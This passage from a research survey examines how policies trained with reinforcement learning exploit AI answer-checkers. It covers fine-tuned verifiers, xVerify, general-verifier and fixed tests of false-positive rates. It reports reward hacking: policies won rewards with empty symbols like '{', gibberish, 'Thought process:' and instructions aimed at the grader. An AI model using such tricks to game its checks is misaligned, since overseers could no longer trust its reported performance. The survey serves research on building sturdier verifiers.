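None of this explains why the fine-tuned verifier failed and the untrained one did not, given that their false positive rates were about the same. One likely reason is that the training examples came from a strong model making a real attempt at mathematics problems, so the wrong answers were mostly plausible numbers and formulas. The verifier would have had little or no practice in rejecting a lone bracket or a page of symbols. Training it to be brief may also have hurt if it made the verifier more likely to give a verdict before comparing anything, as in the gibberish example. Huang and colleagues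 did not test these possibilities separately.

The two verifiers also had different prompts. The untrained model's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, with a random string as an example. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the original question but not this instruction. Random strings were one of the two main exploits, so the omission could have mattered a great deal, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. But the omission cannot be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues also gave General-verifier the question without the instruction, and its reward stayed close to the oracle on DeepScaleR. Rerunning the fine-tuned verifier with the instruction added would show how much of the failure was due to the prompt.

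A difference in standards is unlikely to explain why the fine-tuned verifier and the oracle disagreed. GPT-4o supplied both the fine-tuning labels and the oracle reward, so the verifier had been trained to match the judgments of the model it was later checked against. The two disagreed once the policy began producing answers unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

### A verifier that does not write out its reasoning

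Huang and colleagues also trained a policy on DeepScaleR with xVerify-3B and recorded these results:

| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Gap | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 | 6.9 |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 | 15.2 |
| 300 | 0.5233 | 0.5203 | 0.0030 | 18.6 |
| 350 | 0.5338 | 0.5303 | 0.0035 | 17.2 |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 0.0035 | 16.2 |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 | 19.3 |
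| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0028 | 21.7 |

The gap never exceeded 0.004, or four extra acceptances per thousand responses, and it did not grow. The AIME score tripled over the same period. AIME answers are whole numbers, which rules can check reliably, so this improvement doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgement. The policy had evidently not learned to exploit the checker by step 550.

That is only about 100 steps beyond the point where the fine-tuned verifier failed on the same data. That failure also took longest to appear on DeepScaleR. A run on WebInstruct-Verified, where it began at about step 200, would have been a harder test.

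Huang and colleagues suggest that generative verifiers are more vulnerable because an answer can disrupt their reasoning. The bracket and gibberish examples both fit this explanation. In the first, the verifier reached its wrong verdict by writing out an argument about sets, which a model that only outputs "correct" or "incorrect" could not have done. In the second, the verifier's reasoning broke down as soon as it copied the string.

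The other training runs count against a general rule that discriminative verifiers are harder to exploit than generative ones. The untrained verifier and general-verifier both wrote out their reasoning, and neither showed a widening gap on DeepScaleR. Only one of the three generative verifiers failed there, so the fact that a single discriminative verifier didn't fail doesn't show that its format protected it. Huang and colleagues' fixed attack tests are stronger evidence for the rule, since xVerify accepted far fewer planted nonsense answers than the other small verifiers. However, ByteDance had switched to a verifier that reasons, partly to make exploitation harder.

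A second explanation is that xVerify's training suited the job better. Chen and colleagues trained it on 43,204 examples, with responses from models that ranged from weak older chatbots to reasoning models. Weak models make a wider variety of mistakes, so its training data probably contained many more odd answers than one strong model would produce. GPT-4o labelled every example twice, and people checked the difficult mathematics problems and any example on which the two labels disagreed. Human annotators had instructions to mark a response as incorrect if it never settled on a clear answer, or if it was irrelevant but happened to contain the right one. xVerify's prompt includes the same rule for unclear final answers. All of this would help a verifier reject "{" whether or not it wrote out its reasoning.

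This explanation fits the contrast between xVerify and the fine-tuned verifier, and it would also account for general-verifier, which had large-scale training too. It doesn't account for the untrained model, which had no verification training but still wasn't exploited, perhaps because of the warning in its prompt. xVerify-3B differs from the fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B in other ways. It has twice as many parameters, it reads whole responses rather than just extracted answers, and Chen and colleagues built it from Meta's Llama 3.2 rather than a Qwen model. To isolate the effect of written reasoning, researchers would have to train two verifiers from the same model on the same examples, one with reasoning and one without, and then train policies against both. So far, the breadth of the training data explains the results at least as well as the lack of reasoning.

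Chen and colleagues had also used a larger version, xVerify-7B, as a source of reward. They trained two policies with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared rewards from xVerify with rewards from the Hugging Face rules. People checked all the answers in the final evaluation. The Qwen policy's average over seven benchmarks rose from 54.6% to 73.0% with xVerify and to 72.2% with the rules. The Llama policy's average rose from 57.2% to 61.2% with xVerify and to 60.4% with the rules.

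The human grading makes it very unlikely that either xVerify-trained policy had switched to empty answers, and the second policy shows that the result was not limited to Qwen. But the advantage over the rules is only 0.8 points in both cases, which is within the sampling error of tests this size. Chen and colleagues say the rules caused reward hacking because the policy learned always to put its answer in a box. This is much milder than the exploits above, since the boxed answer still had to be right to earn a reward. The runs were also fairly short, at about 300 steps each (15 passes through 20,400 problems, with 1,024 problems per step), so a failure as late as the one on DeepScaleR would not have had time to appear.

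## Whether a more accurate checker trains a better model

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker was slightly more accurate than the untrained one on a fixed test, but training with it produced a worse model. Other researchers have compared checkers with much larger differences in accuracy, or added a known number of errors to a nearly perfect checker. In these studies, the weakest checkers usually produced poor models. Among reasonably good checkers, accuracy on a fixed test did not reliably predict which one would produce the best model.

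### Weak and strong judges

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, to test answer checkers. It is also called *VerifyBench* but is separate from Li and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers used several of the checkers they had tested to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems. They report large gains with the two strongest checkers and say that weaker ones may even make the model worse. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, checkers with an accuracy of 81% or below left the model worse than before training, while those at 92% or above improved it.

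| Judge | Accuracy on the benchmark | Signal left if errors were random | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Better |

No judge in the experiment scored between 81% and 92%, so the results don't locate a threshold.

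The third column applies the factor $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ from the discussion of random errors. Half of the benchmark's responses are correct, so a judge with accuracy $a$ has

$$1 - \rho^+ - \rho^- = 2a - 1$$

With random errors at these rates, Qwen3-1.7B would still preserve 62% of the true signal, and the policy should have improved, but more slowly. Either the judge's errors were not random, or it was much less accurate on the policy's own responses than on the benchmark. Both explanations remain possible because Yan and colleagues give no error rates from the training runs and say their work does not address reward hacking. The policy had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so it had more ability to lose than a base model.

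Checker accuracy mattered even when the policy could not adapt to the checker. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues had a mathematics model write 64 solutions to each training question, kept only those that a given checker accepted, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. Solutions accepted by gpt-oss-20b produced a better model than those accepted by the less accurate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The checker filtered the data only once, so this result reflects the effect of ordinary mistakes in the data rather than exploitation.

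A single accuracy figure also depends heavily on the test. Math-Verify, Hugging Face's rule-based checker, scored 67.0% on this benchmark, well below Qwen3-1.7B. It scored 85.6% on numerical answers but was close to guessing on multiple-choice and text answers. On a harder version of the benchmark, where 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, Math-Verify scored 76.0% and Qwen3-4B scored 72.4%, while a checker that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%.

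### Replacing rules with a model

xVerify shows how little a large gain in accuracy can be worth in training. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 90.4% on Yan and colleagues' benchmark, 23 points above Math-Verify. Yet the 7-billion-parameter version had beaten the rules by only 0.8 points as a reward in Chen and colleagues' runs. Gupta and Joshi report a somewhat larger gain for TinyV, a small model that Xu and colleagues trained to recheck answers the rules had rejected. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

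The gains from a more accurate checker are probably small because the mistakes rule-based checkers make are mostly harmless. When the rules reject a correct answer, they often accept other correct attempts at the same problem, so the policy still gets some reward for solving it. A better checker recovers the lost signal, but there may be little to recover when most answers are plain numbers.

Rule-based checkers fall further behind model-based ones when the answers are complicated. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, and had people decide. o3 was right in 158 of them, so it is the better one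 to trust when the two disagree. The sample leaves out every case where they agreed, so it doesn't measure either checker's overall error rate.

The team then built a training set of 248,000 such problems. Of the setups they compared, the best used GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, as the verifier and left out multiple-choice questions. Four policies trained on the new problems beat their starting models by 7 to 18 points on a benchmark of similar questions. o3 graded that benchmark, so the policies could in principle have gained points by learning to write answers that mislead language models in general. But they also gained 7.5 to 17.5 points on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation. These gains reflect both the new problems and the verifier, so they overstate what the verifier alone contributed.

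Aggarwal and colleagues also found that a larger judge did not always produce a better policy. In a separate set of experiments, the judge ranked several responses against each other instead of checking each against a reference. A judge trained on the policy's own outputs produced better policies than the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was only prompted. A judge's skill on the responses it will see during training may therefore matter more than its general ability.

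### Adding errors at random

Real judges differ in many ways at once. To control the errors, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, started with a checker that made almost none and deliberately corrupted its results during training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and scored the model on 90 other problems using the uncorrupted results.

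In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they inverted all the test results for its group of 16 responses together with probability $p$. The table gives the score late in training, averaged over three to six runs per setting.

| Groups inverted | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

Inverting one group in five cost less than a point on average, although the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. GRPO's formula explains much of this tolerance. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so the expected advantage is

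$$\mathbb{E}[A'_i] = (1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)\,A_i$$

At $p = 0.2$, the average signal about correctness still points in the right direction, at 60% of its full strength. At $p = 0.5$, it is zero.

Errors in individual rewards did more damage than errors affecting whole groups. At a rate of 10%, inverting the rewards of whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, but inverting individual rewards lowered it to 0.864, in two runs. The expected reward is the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from how GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all 16 responses are correct. Every advantage is then zero, whether the rewards are all accurate or all inverted. But if the checker wrongly rejects just one response, that response gets an advantage of nearly −4 and the others get about +0.25 each. With 10% of individual rewards inverted, at least one such error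 would occur in 81% of all-correct groups. These false contrasts average out over many groups, but they make each update noisier and become more common as the policy improves.

The experiment probably overstates how well a policy can learn about correctness from bad verdicts. The researchers never corrupted the −0.25 penalty for responses with no code block. Even with verdicts inverted for half the groups, the best score averaged 0.599, against 0.487 before training. Many early responses ran out of space before reaching an answer, so some of the improvement at every noise level may come from learning to finish.

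Studies of random reward errors in mathematics training disagree about how much error a policy can tolerate. Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 40% of questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model. They trained for a fixed time, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model and without GRPO's usual limit on how much one update can gain. Restoring that limit raised the score by about 6 points in a short test, so their setup explains some of the loss.

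Results on Qwen models need particular care, because a model that improves on a benchmark with random rewards can make any checker look adequate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

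### Real judges on the same problems

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the policy reached 0.871 and stayed there. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and fell to 0.652 by the end, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Even that peak was below the 0.817 reached by the policy trained with 40% of groups inverted.

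The rising reward and falling score look like exploitation, but the 4B judge may simply have accepted a large share of the wrong programs from the start, leaving the policy little to learn from. The judge's recall was above 90%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between about 0.72 and 0.85. If 70% of the programs were correct, even a judge that accepted everything would have an F1 score of 0.82.

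The curve for the judge's reward also comes from training problems, while the curve for the true score comes from held-out problems. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and did not identify a particular trick the policy had learned. The judge's task was also harder than most answer checking, since it involved working out what a program would do instead of comparing an answer with a reference.

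### Cheap judges for detailed marking schemes

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) later tested a much wider range of judges on tasks with no single correct answer. The tasks were medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good response. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted total. From 52 candidate judges, the researchers chose 12 for training experiments with Qwen3 policies of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured the judges' agreement with three expensive reference models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) and used the same three models to score the finished policies.

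Checkers that agreed more closely with the references did not reliably train better policies. On the full set of medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with the references more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but its policy scored 0.37 and Grok 4.20's scored 0.46. The policy trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, scored 0.45. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 31B had an F1 score of 0.83 and Gemma 4 26B had 0.76, but both trained policies that scored 0.34.

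Two judges had nearly the same agreement, with F1 scores of about 0.76 on the hard medical questions. But when one of them, Qwen3 8B, judged a policy that had started as the same model, the policy ended up worse than before training. This run appears in the appendix but not in the main charts. A model may overlook faults that it tends to produce itself, but the study doesn't establish the cause. With LFM2 24B, the weakest judge with an F1 score of 0.54, the smallest policy ended well below its starting score, while the largest still improved on the hard questions.

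One reason for the mismatch is that GRPO uses only the differences in score between responses to the same question. If a judge scores every response too low by the same amount, it makes many errors, but the advantages are still exactly right. A judge that makes fewer errors can do more harm if those errors change which response scores higher.

Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B. Averaged over all the tasks, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored one point below those trained with the best judge available for each task. Picking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy left an average gap of 2.7 points, and a gap of 6.2 points on the full medical set.

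"Good enough" here means close to the best judge the researchers used in training. They never trained a policy with any of the three reference models, because it would have cost too much, so nobody knows how much better such a policy would be. They also chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, which a team starting a new project would not have.

The result also may not apply to checking answers against a reference, where one wrong verdict can turn a reward of 0 into 1. In a rubric, one wrongly accepted criterion usually changes only part of the reward.

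### Where the evidence conflicts

These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested a different kind of error from the random flips, as Gupta and Joshi point out. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. The checker then rewarded the same mistake every time the question came up, and the model already tended to make that mistake. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the references replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. The loss was steady, unlike the sudden collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw. Each wrong reference rewards a mistake on one question, whereas "Thought Process:" earned a reward on nearly every question.

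A repeatable error does not always lead to exploitation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhang in which programming tests accepted some incorrect programs. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. The policy apparently never found a general way to write incorrect programs that passed.

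The results seem to conflict mostly because policies can find and repeat some checkers' errors but not others', though the evidence comes largely from comparing studies with different models, tasks and training settings. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye tested both random errors and real judges on the same problems, but did not match the error rates of the two. A more direct test would measure how often a real judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects responses during training, then train a second copy of the same starting policy with random errors at those rates. If the second copy did much better, the pattern of the judge's errors would explain the difference.

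Researchers also disagree about whether wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections when both are random. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a study by Rad and colleagues in which two checkers kept the same share of the true signal, 0.3. The policy scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker. The survey also credits Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye with advising developers to put precision first, but in the revised version of their paper they say their experiments cannot support a general preference. They had applied each kind of error to a whole group of responses at once, so every response passed if only wrong acceptances occurred and failed if only wrong rejections occurred. In both cases the rewards were all equal, which gave GRPO no information about correctness, so the experiment could not show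 which error was worse.

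## What fixed tests of checkers reveal, and what they miss

Researchers can test a checker without training a policy against it, which would take a lot of time and compute to do for every candidate. They take a question with a known answer, pair it with a response that cannot be correct, such as a single colon, and run the checker on it. They repeat this over many questions and count how many responses the checker accepts. Since every response is wrong, each acceptance is a false positive, and the researchers don't have to label any responses.

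In fixed tests, many language models used as checkers accept empty responses, sometimes on most of the questions. The results are less useful for predicting which checkers a policy will later exploit.

### Ten responses with no content

Zhao and colleagues built a test of this kind after their own training run collapsed. Four of the ten responses they chose were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openings with no solution after them: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution".

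The questions came from five benchmarks. Three covered mathematics: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH, and AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. The other two, a multi-subject exam set and NaturalReasoning, covered general knowledge and reasoning. Each judge assessed ten responses to each of the 18,252 questions, giving more than 180,000 verdicts. General-purpose models were instructed to reply only YES or NO, and to choose NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete. Models trained for verification used their own standard prompts.

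| Judge | Average false-positive rate (%) | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge (trained for verification) | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| general-verifier (trained for verification) | 9.7 | 87.0 |
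| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Su and colleagues' verifier | 1.1 | 11.5 |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses poorly predicts these failures. On Yan and colleagues' benchmark of correct and incorrect responses, Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% and GPT-4o scored 94.2%, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses more than four times as often as GPT-4o did. General-verifier scored only 67.7% on the same benchmark but had a lower average false-positive rate than either model.

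The averages also hide large differences between responses. On AIME problems, general-verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and a blank space 50.5% of the time, but almost never accepted "Solution" or a full stop. Its average of 14.7% on that benchmark understates the risk in training, because a policy can settle on whichever response earns the most reward instead of choosing among the ten at random.

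The rate also depends on the kind of question, and the effect differs between judges. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 4.7% on school arithmetic to 28.2% on AIME, while o1's fell from 17.6% to 0.4%. Testing either model on only one of these benchmarks could give a badly misleading result.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for the oracle reward in the training runs described earlier. In Zhao and colleagues' test on MATH, GPT-4o accepted a colon 10.0% of the time and "Thought process:" 22.3% of the time. An oracle can therefore share the weakness it is supposed to detect. These rates may not apply to the training runs, though, because Huang and colleagues used a different prompt, which asked for a step-by-step explanation.

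### Newer judges

Zhao and colleagues' judges date from 2025 or earlier. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested the same ten responses on several other judges, including models from the newer Qwen3 family. It counted a question as a failure if the judge accepted any of the ten, so its failure rates are higher than averages over single responses would be. On MATH, the failure rate was 82.9% for Qwen3-30B, 68.0% for Llama-3.3-70B and 60.7% for the small Gemma 3 4B. On GSM8K, all three were above 92%. The older Qwen2.5-7B failed on 55.1% of the MATH questions by the same count, so there was no sign that newer judges were less vulnerable.

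Few tests of 2026 models exist. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two open Qwen models released that year on 471 mathematics problems, using 14 short responses that contained no solution. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the other twelve. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of the problems, but it accepted "{" on 84.7%. A test limited to Zhao and colleagues' ten responses would have missed this, because "{" is not among them.

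There appear to be no comparable published results for the leading closed models of 2026. The newest closed models with known rates are those in the table above, and they are too old for their rates to provide much evidence about their successors.

### Size, written reasoning and the question

Larger judges are not reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false-positive rate, but it was useless as a judge because its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa 0.10). The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The pattern was similar on all five benchmarks, but it may be specific to Qwen2.5, since the two Llama 3 models accepted empty responses about equally often despite a large difference in size.

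Two changes to the judging procedure had large effects. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues prompted the judge to reason in writing, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. In the other, they kept the one-word verdict but gave the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question. The table gives average false-positive rates in percent.

| Benchmark | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and voting | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and voting | 7B, no question |
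|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |

Reasoning and voting helped the larger model on average but badly hurt the smaller one. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B went from being a fairly strict judge to accepting nearly 90% of empty responses. The experiment added reasoning and voting together, so it cannot separate their effects. Voting corrects only occasional mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts a response most of the time, taking the majority of five verdicts makes that mistake more likely.

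Leaving out the question almost eliminated false positives on the mathematical benchmarks, but the larger model still accepted half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning. Zhao and colleagues recommend this omission for mathematics and warn that a judge often needs the question in other subjects.

### Whether large judges solve the problem themselves

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution rather than with the submitted response. Their suspicion came from Claude 4, which sometimes did this openly despite its instructions. They rarely saw other models do it. A judge that works this way would accept any response to a question it can solve, because its own solution would match the reference.

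The main evidence for this is the effect of removing the question, since a judge cannot solve a problem it has not seen. The reasoning experiment offers some further support. When they reasoned in writing, all four judges that Zhao and colleagues tested accepted empty responses most often on GSM8K, less often on MATH and least often on AIME. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 77.9%, 42.5% and about 8%. A judge that accepts when its own solution matches the reference would be expected to show this pattern, because it will solve easy problems more often than hard ones.

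In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found independent evidence that judges rely on their own knowledge. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and instructed judges to accept responses that matched the new reference and reject those that matched the old one. On one set of science questions, swapping in random answers lowered Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 92.7% to 35.1% and GPT-4o's from 98.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy barely dropped when the new reference agreed with the judge's prior beliefs. Larger models did not consistently do better, and on another set of questions Qwen2.5-32B was more affected than Qwen2.5-7B.

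Newer reasoning models resisted much better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the science questions. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the version that doesn't fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. However, Lee and colleagues used complete sentences as responses, and their judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the swapped reference, whereas Zhao and colleagues' judges accepted responses that contained no answer. Lee and colleagues' results support only one part of the hypothesis, that judges neglect the reference.

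Other results don't fit the idea that the judge solves every problem. In the standard test, Llama-3-70B had to reply with one word, and it accepted 89.1% of the empty responses on AIME, more than on school arithmetic. It is very unlikely to have solved that many competition problems without writing out any steps. A simpler explanation is that the judge checks whether the reference looks like a reasonable answer to the question and overlooks the response. It would then say YES almost every time, because the references are correct.

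Judges also accept empty responses when the prompt omits the question, which cannot be explained by the judge solving the problem. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate of 50.1% on NaturalReasoning is one example. In Lyu and colleagues' mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and "{" on 69% without seeing the question. In Zhao and colleagues' version without the question, the same model accepted "Thought process:" on only 12.1% of MATH problems, but the problems and prompts differed, and Lyu and colleagues' prompt allowed the judge to reason. Omitting the question is therefore not a dependable remedy, and solving the problem is probably only one of several reasons why judges accept empty responses.

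### Thirteen patterns on 471 problems

Huang and colleagues built a wider test after a policy had exploited their fine-tuned verifier. They wrote examples of 13 patterns, starting with the empty symbols and gibberish from that training run. They added others, such as a bare "Correct", a claim that the answer is right with a vague reason, and instructions to the grader on what to decide. For each of 471 problems from DeepScaleR, they picked one example of each pattern at random, which gave 6,123 responses. They tested 16 verifiers on these responses, and the table gives the acceptance rates, in percent, for 11 of them.

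| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Claim with a vague reason | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.4 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4 | 5.5 | 77.9 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 9.8 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| Untrained distilled 1.5B model | 23.6 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
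| Fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5 | 10.6 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| general-verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 7.7 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

At every size, the mathematics-specialised Qwen model accepted far more of these responses than the general model, about four times as many at 1.5 billion parameters and ten times as many at 72 billion. Skill at mathematics is therefore a poor reason to choose a model as a judge. One possible reason for the gap is that intensive training on solving problems makes a model worse at following grading instructions, though the test can't confirm this.

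The two xVerify models accepted almost nothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of written reasoning, as they did for the training run. They add that training a verifier simply to choose between correct and incorrect may teach it to ignore superficial features of the text.

Zhao and colleagues' results count strongly against the first of these reasons. Their general-purpose judges also gave one-word verdicts, yet Llama-3-70B accepted four in five empty responses. A verdict without reasoning evidently offers little protection by itself. Su and colleagues' verifier also answers in one word, but it was trained specially for the task, and its acceptance rate was only 1.1%. The only discriminative models in Huang and colleagues' test were two versions of xVerify, so the test, like the training runs, cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the training. Several large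 generative models also did well, averaging below 2%.

Qwen2.5-72B's results depend heavily on the test setup. It accepted 0.4% of the empty symbols in this test but accepted a colon on 86.6% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' test. Huang and colleagues' usual prompt for untrained models warns about nonsensical answers and leaves out the question, and both features could lower the rate. The apparent effect of model size also reverses between the tests. Qwen2.5-72B did much worse than Qwen2.5-7B with Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt, but somewhat better here.

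General-verifier's results vary just as widely. Li, Wu and Liu found that it accepted almost none of the ten responses on any benchmark, whereas Zhao and colleagues recorded false-positive rates of up to 87.0%. This may be because Li, Wu and Liu read each judge's yes-or-no decision from its first word, while general-verifier normally reasons before deciding. The prompt can also matter. *CompassVerifier* (2025) reports that xVerify and Su and colleagues' verifier failed to follow instructions when given another benchmark's prompt. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, settings and method of reading the verdict, and it may not hold if any of these change before training.

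### Checkers that failed the test but survived training

Huang and colleagues also used four of these verifiers, each combined with rules, in training runs on DeepScaleR, so the test results can be compared with what happened in training. The fine-tuned verifier had the highest average of the four, 18.8%, and was the only one that the policy exploited. xVerify-3B had the lowest average. The policy did not exploit the other two verifiers either, though the untrained 1.5B model accepted 12.3% of the test responses and general-verifier accepted 7.7%, including more than a quarter of the vague claims.

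Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untrained model, and that a stronger policy might. This may be true, but policy strength doesn't fully explain the difference, because the same starting policy, trained on the same problems, learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier. The fine-tuned verifier must have been easier to exploit.

Averaging over different symbols seems to have hidden part of that difference. In Huang and colleagues' test, the two verifiers accepted empty symbols at similar rates, 29.5% and 23.6%. Lyu and colleagues later tested "{", the symbol the policy had used, by itself. The fine-tuned verifier accepted it on 63% of problems and the untrained model on 13%. Across all the patterns and judges they tested, the acceptance rate for a single response differed from the average for its pattern by up to 67 percentage points.

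The test also doesn't measure how often a policy is rewarded for answering honestly. In the xVerify run on DeepScaleR, roughly half of the responses earned a reward. If rewards against the untrained model were similar, a bracket that it accepted 13% of the time would usually have earned less than a real attempt, so training would have discouraged it, except on problems the policy can rarely solve, where even an unreliable trick can earn more. A bracket accepted 63% of the time would have earned more than a typical attempt.

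A policy must also produce a trigger before training can reinforce it, and a fixed test does not measure how often that happens. Lyu and colleagues showed that this matters. They first taught a small policy to write occasional responses containing triggers, then trained it on hard problems three times against each of the two verifiers. The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the untrained model in one. The untrained model's poor test result therefore reflected a real weakness, even though Huang and colleagues' policy never exploited it.

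Gibberish is harder to explain. It was one of the two main exploits against the fine-tuned verifier, yet that verifier accepted it only 10.6% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the untrained model. The untrained model accepted that many random strings even though its usual prompt warns about nonsense, so the warning is less likely to be what protected it in training. Perhaps the policy began writing gibberish only after it had learned to exploit single symbols, when its answers were already breaking down. Huang and colleagues don't report which exploit appeared first, so this is a guess.

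### Checkers that pass the test

A low rate is reassuring only for the responses in the test. Neither set of responses included anything like the template code that confused the judge in Meta's agent benchmark, or answers such as "a correct number between 0 and 10", which Zhipu's policy learned to give. *CompassVerifier* identifies another gap: general-purpose models are poor at recognizing responses that are cut off or stuck in repetition. The paper describes such responses as especially likely to cause reward hacking.

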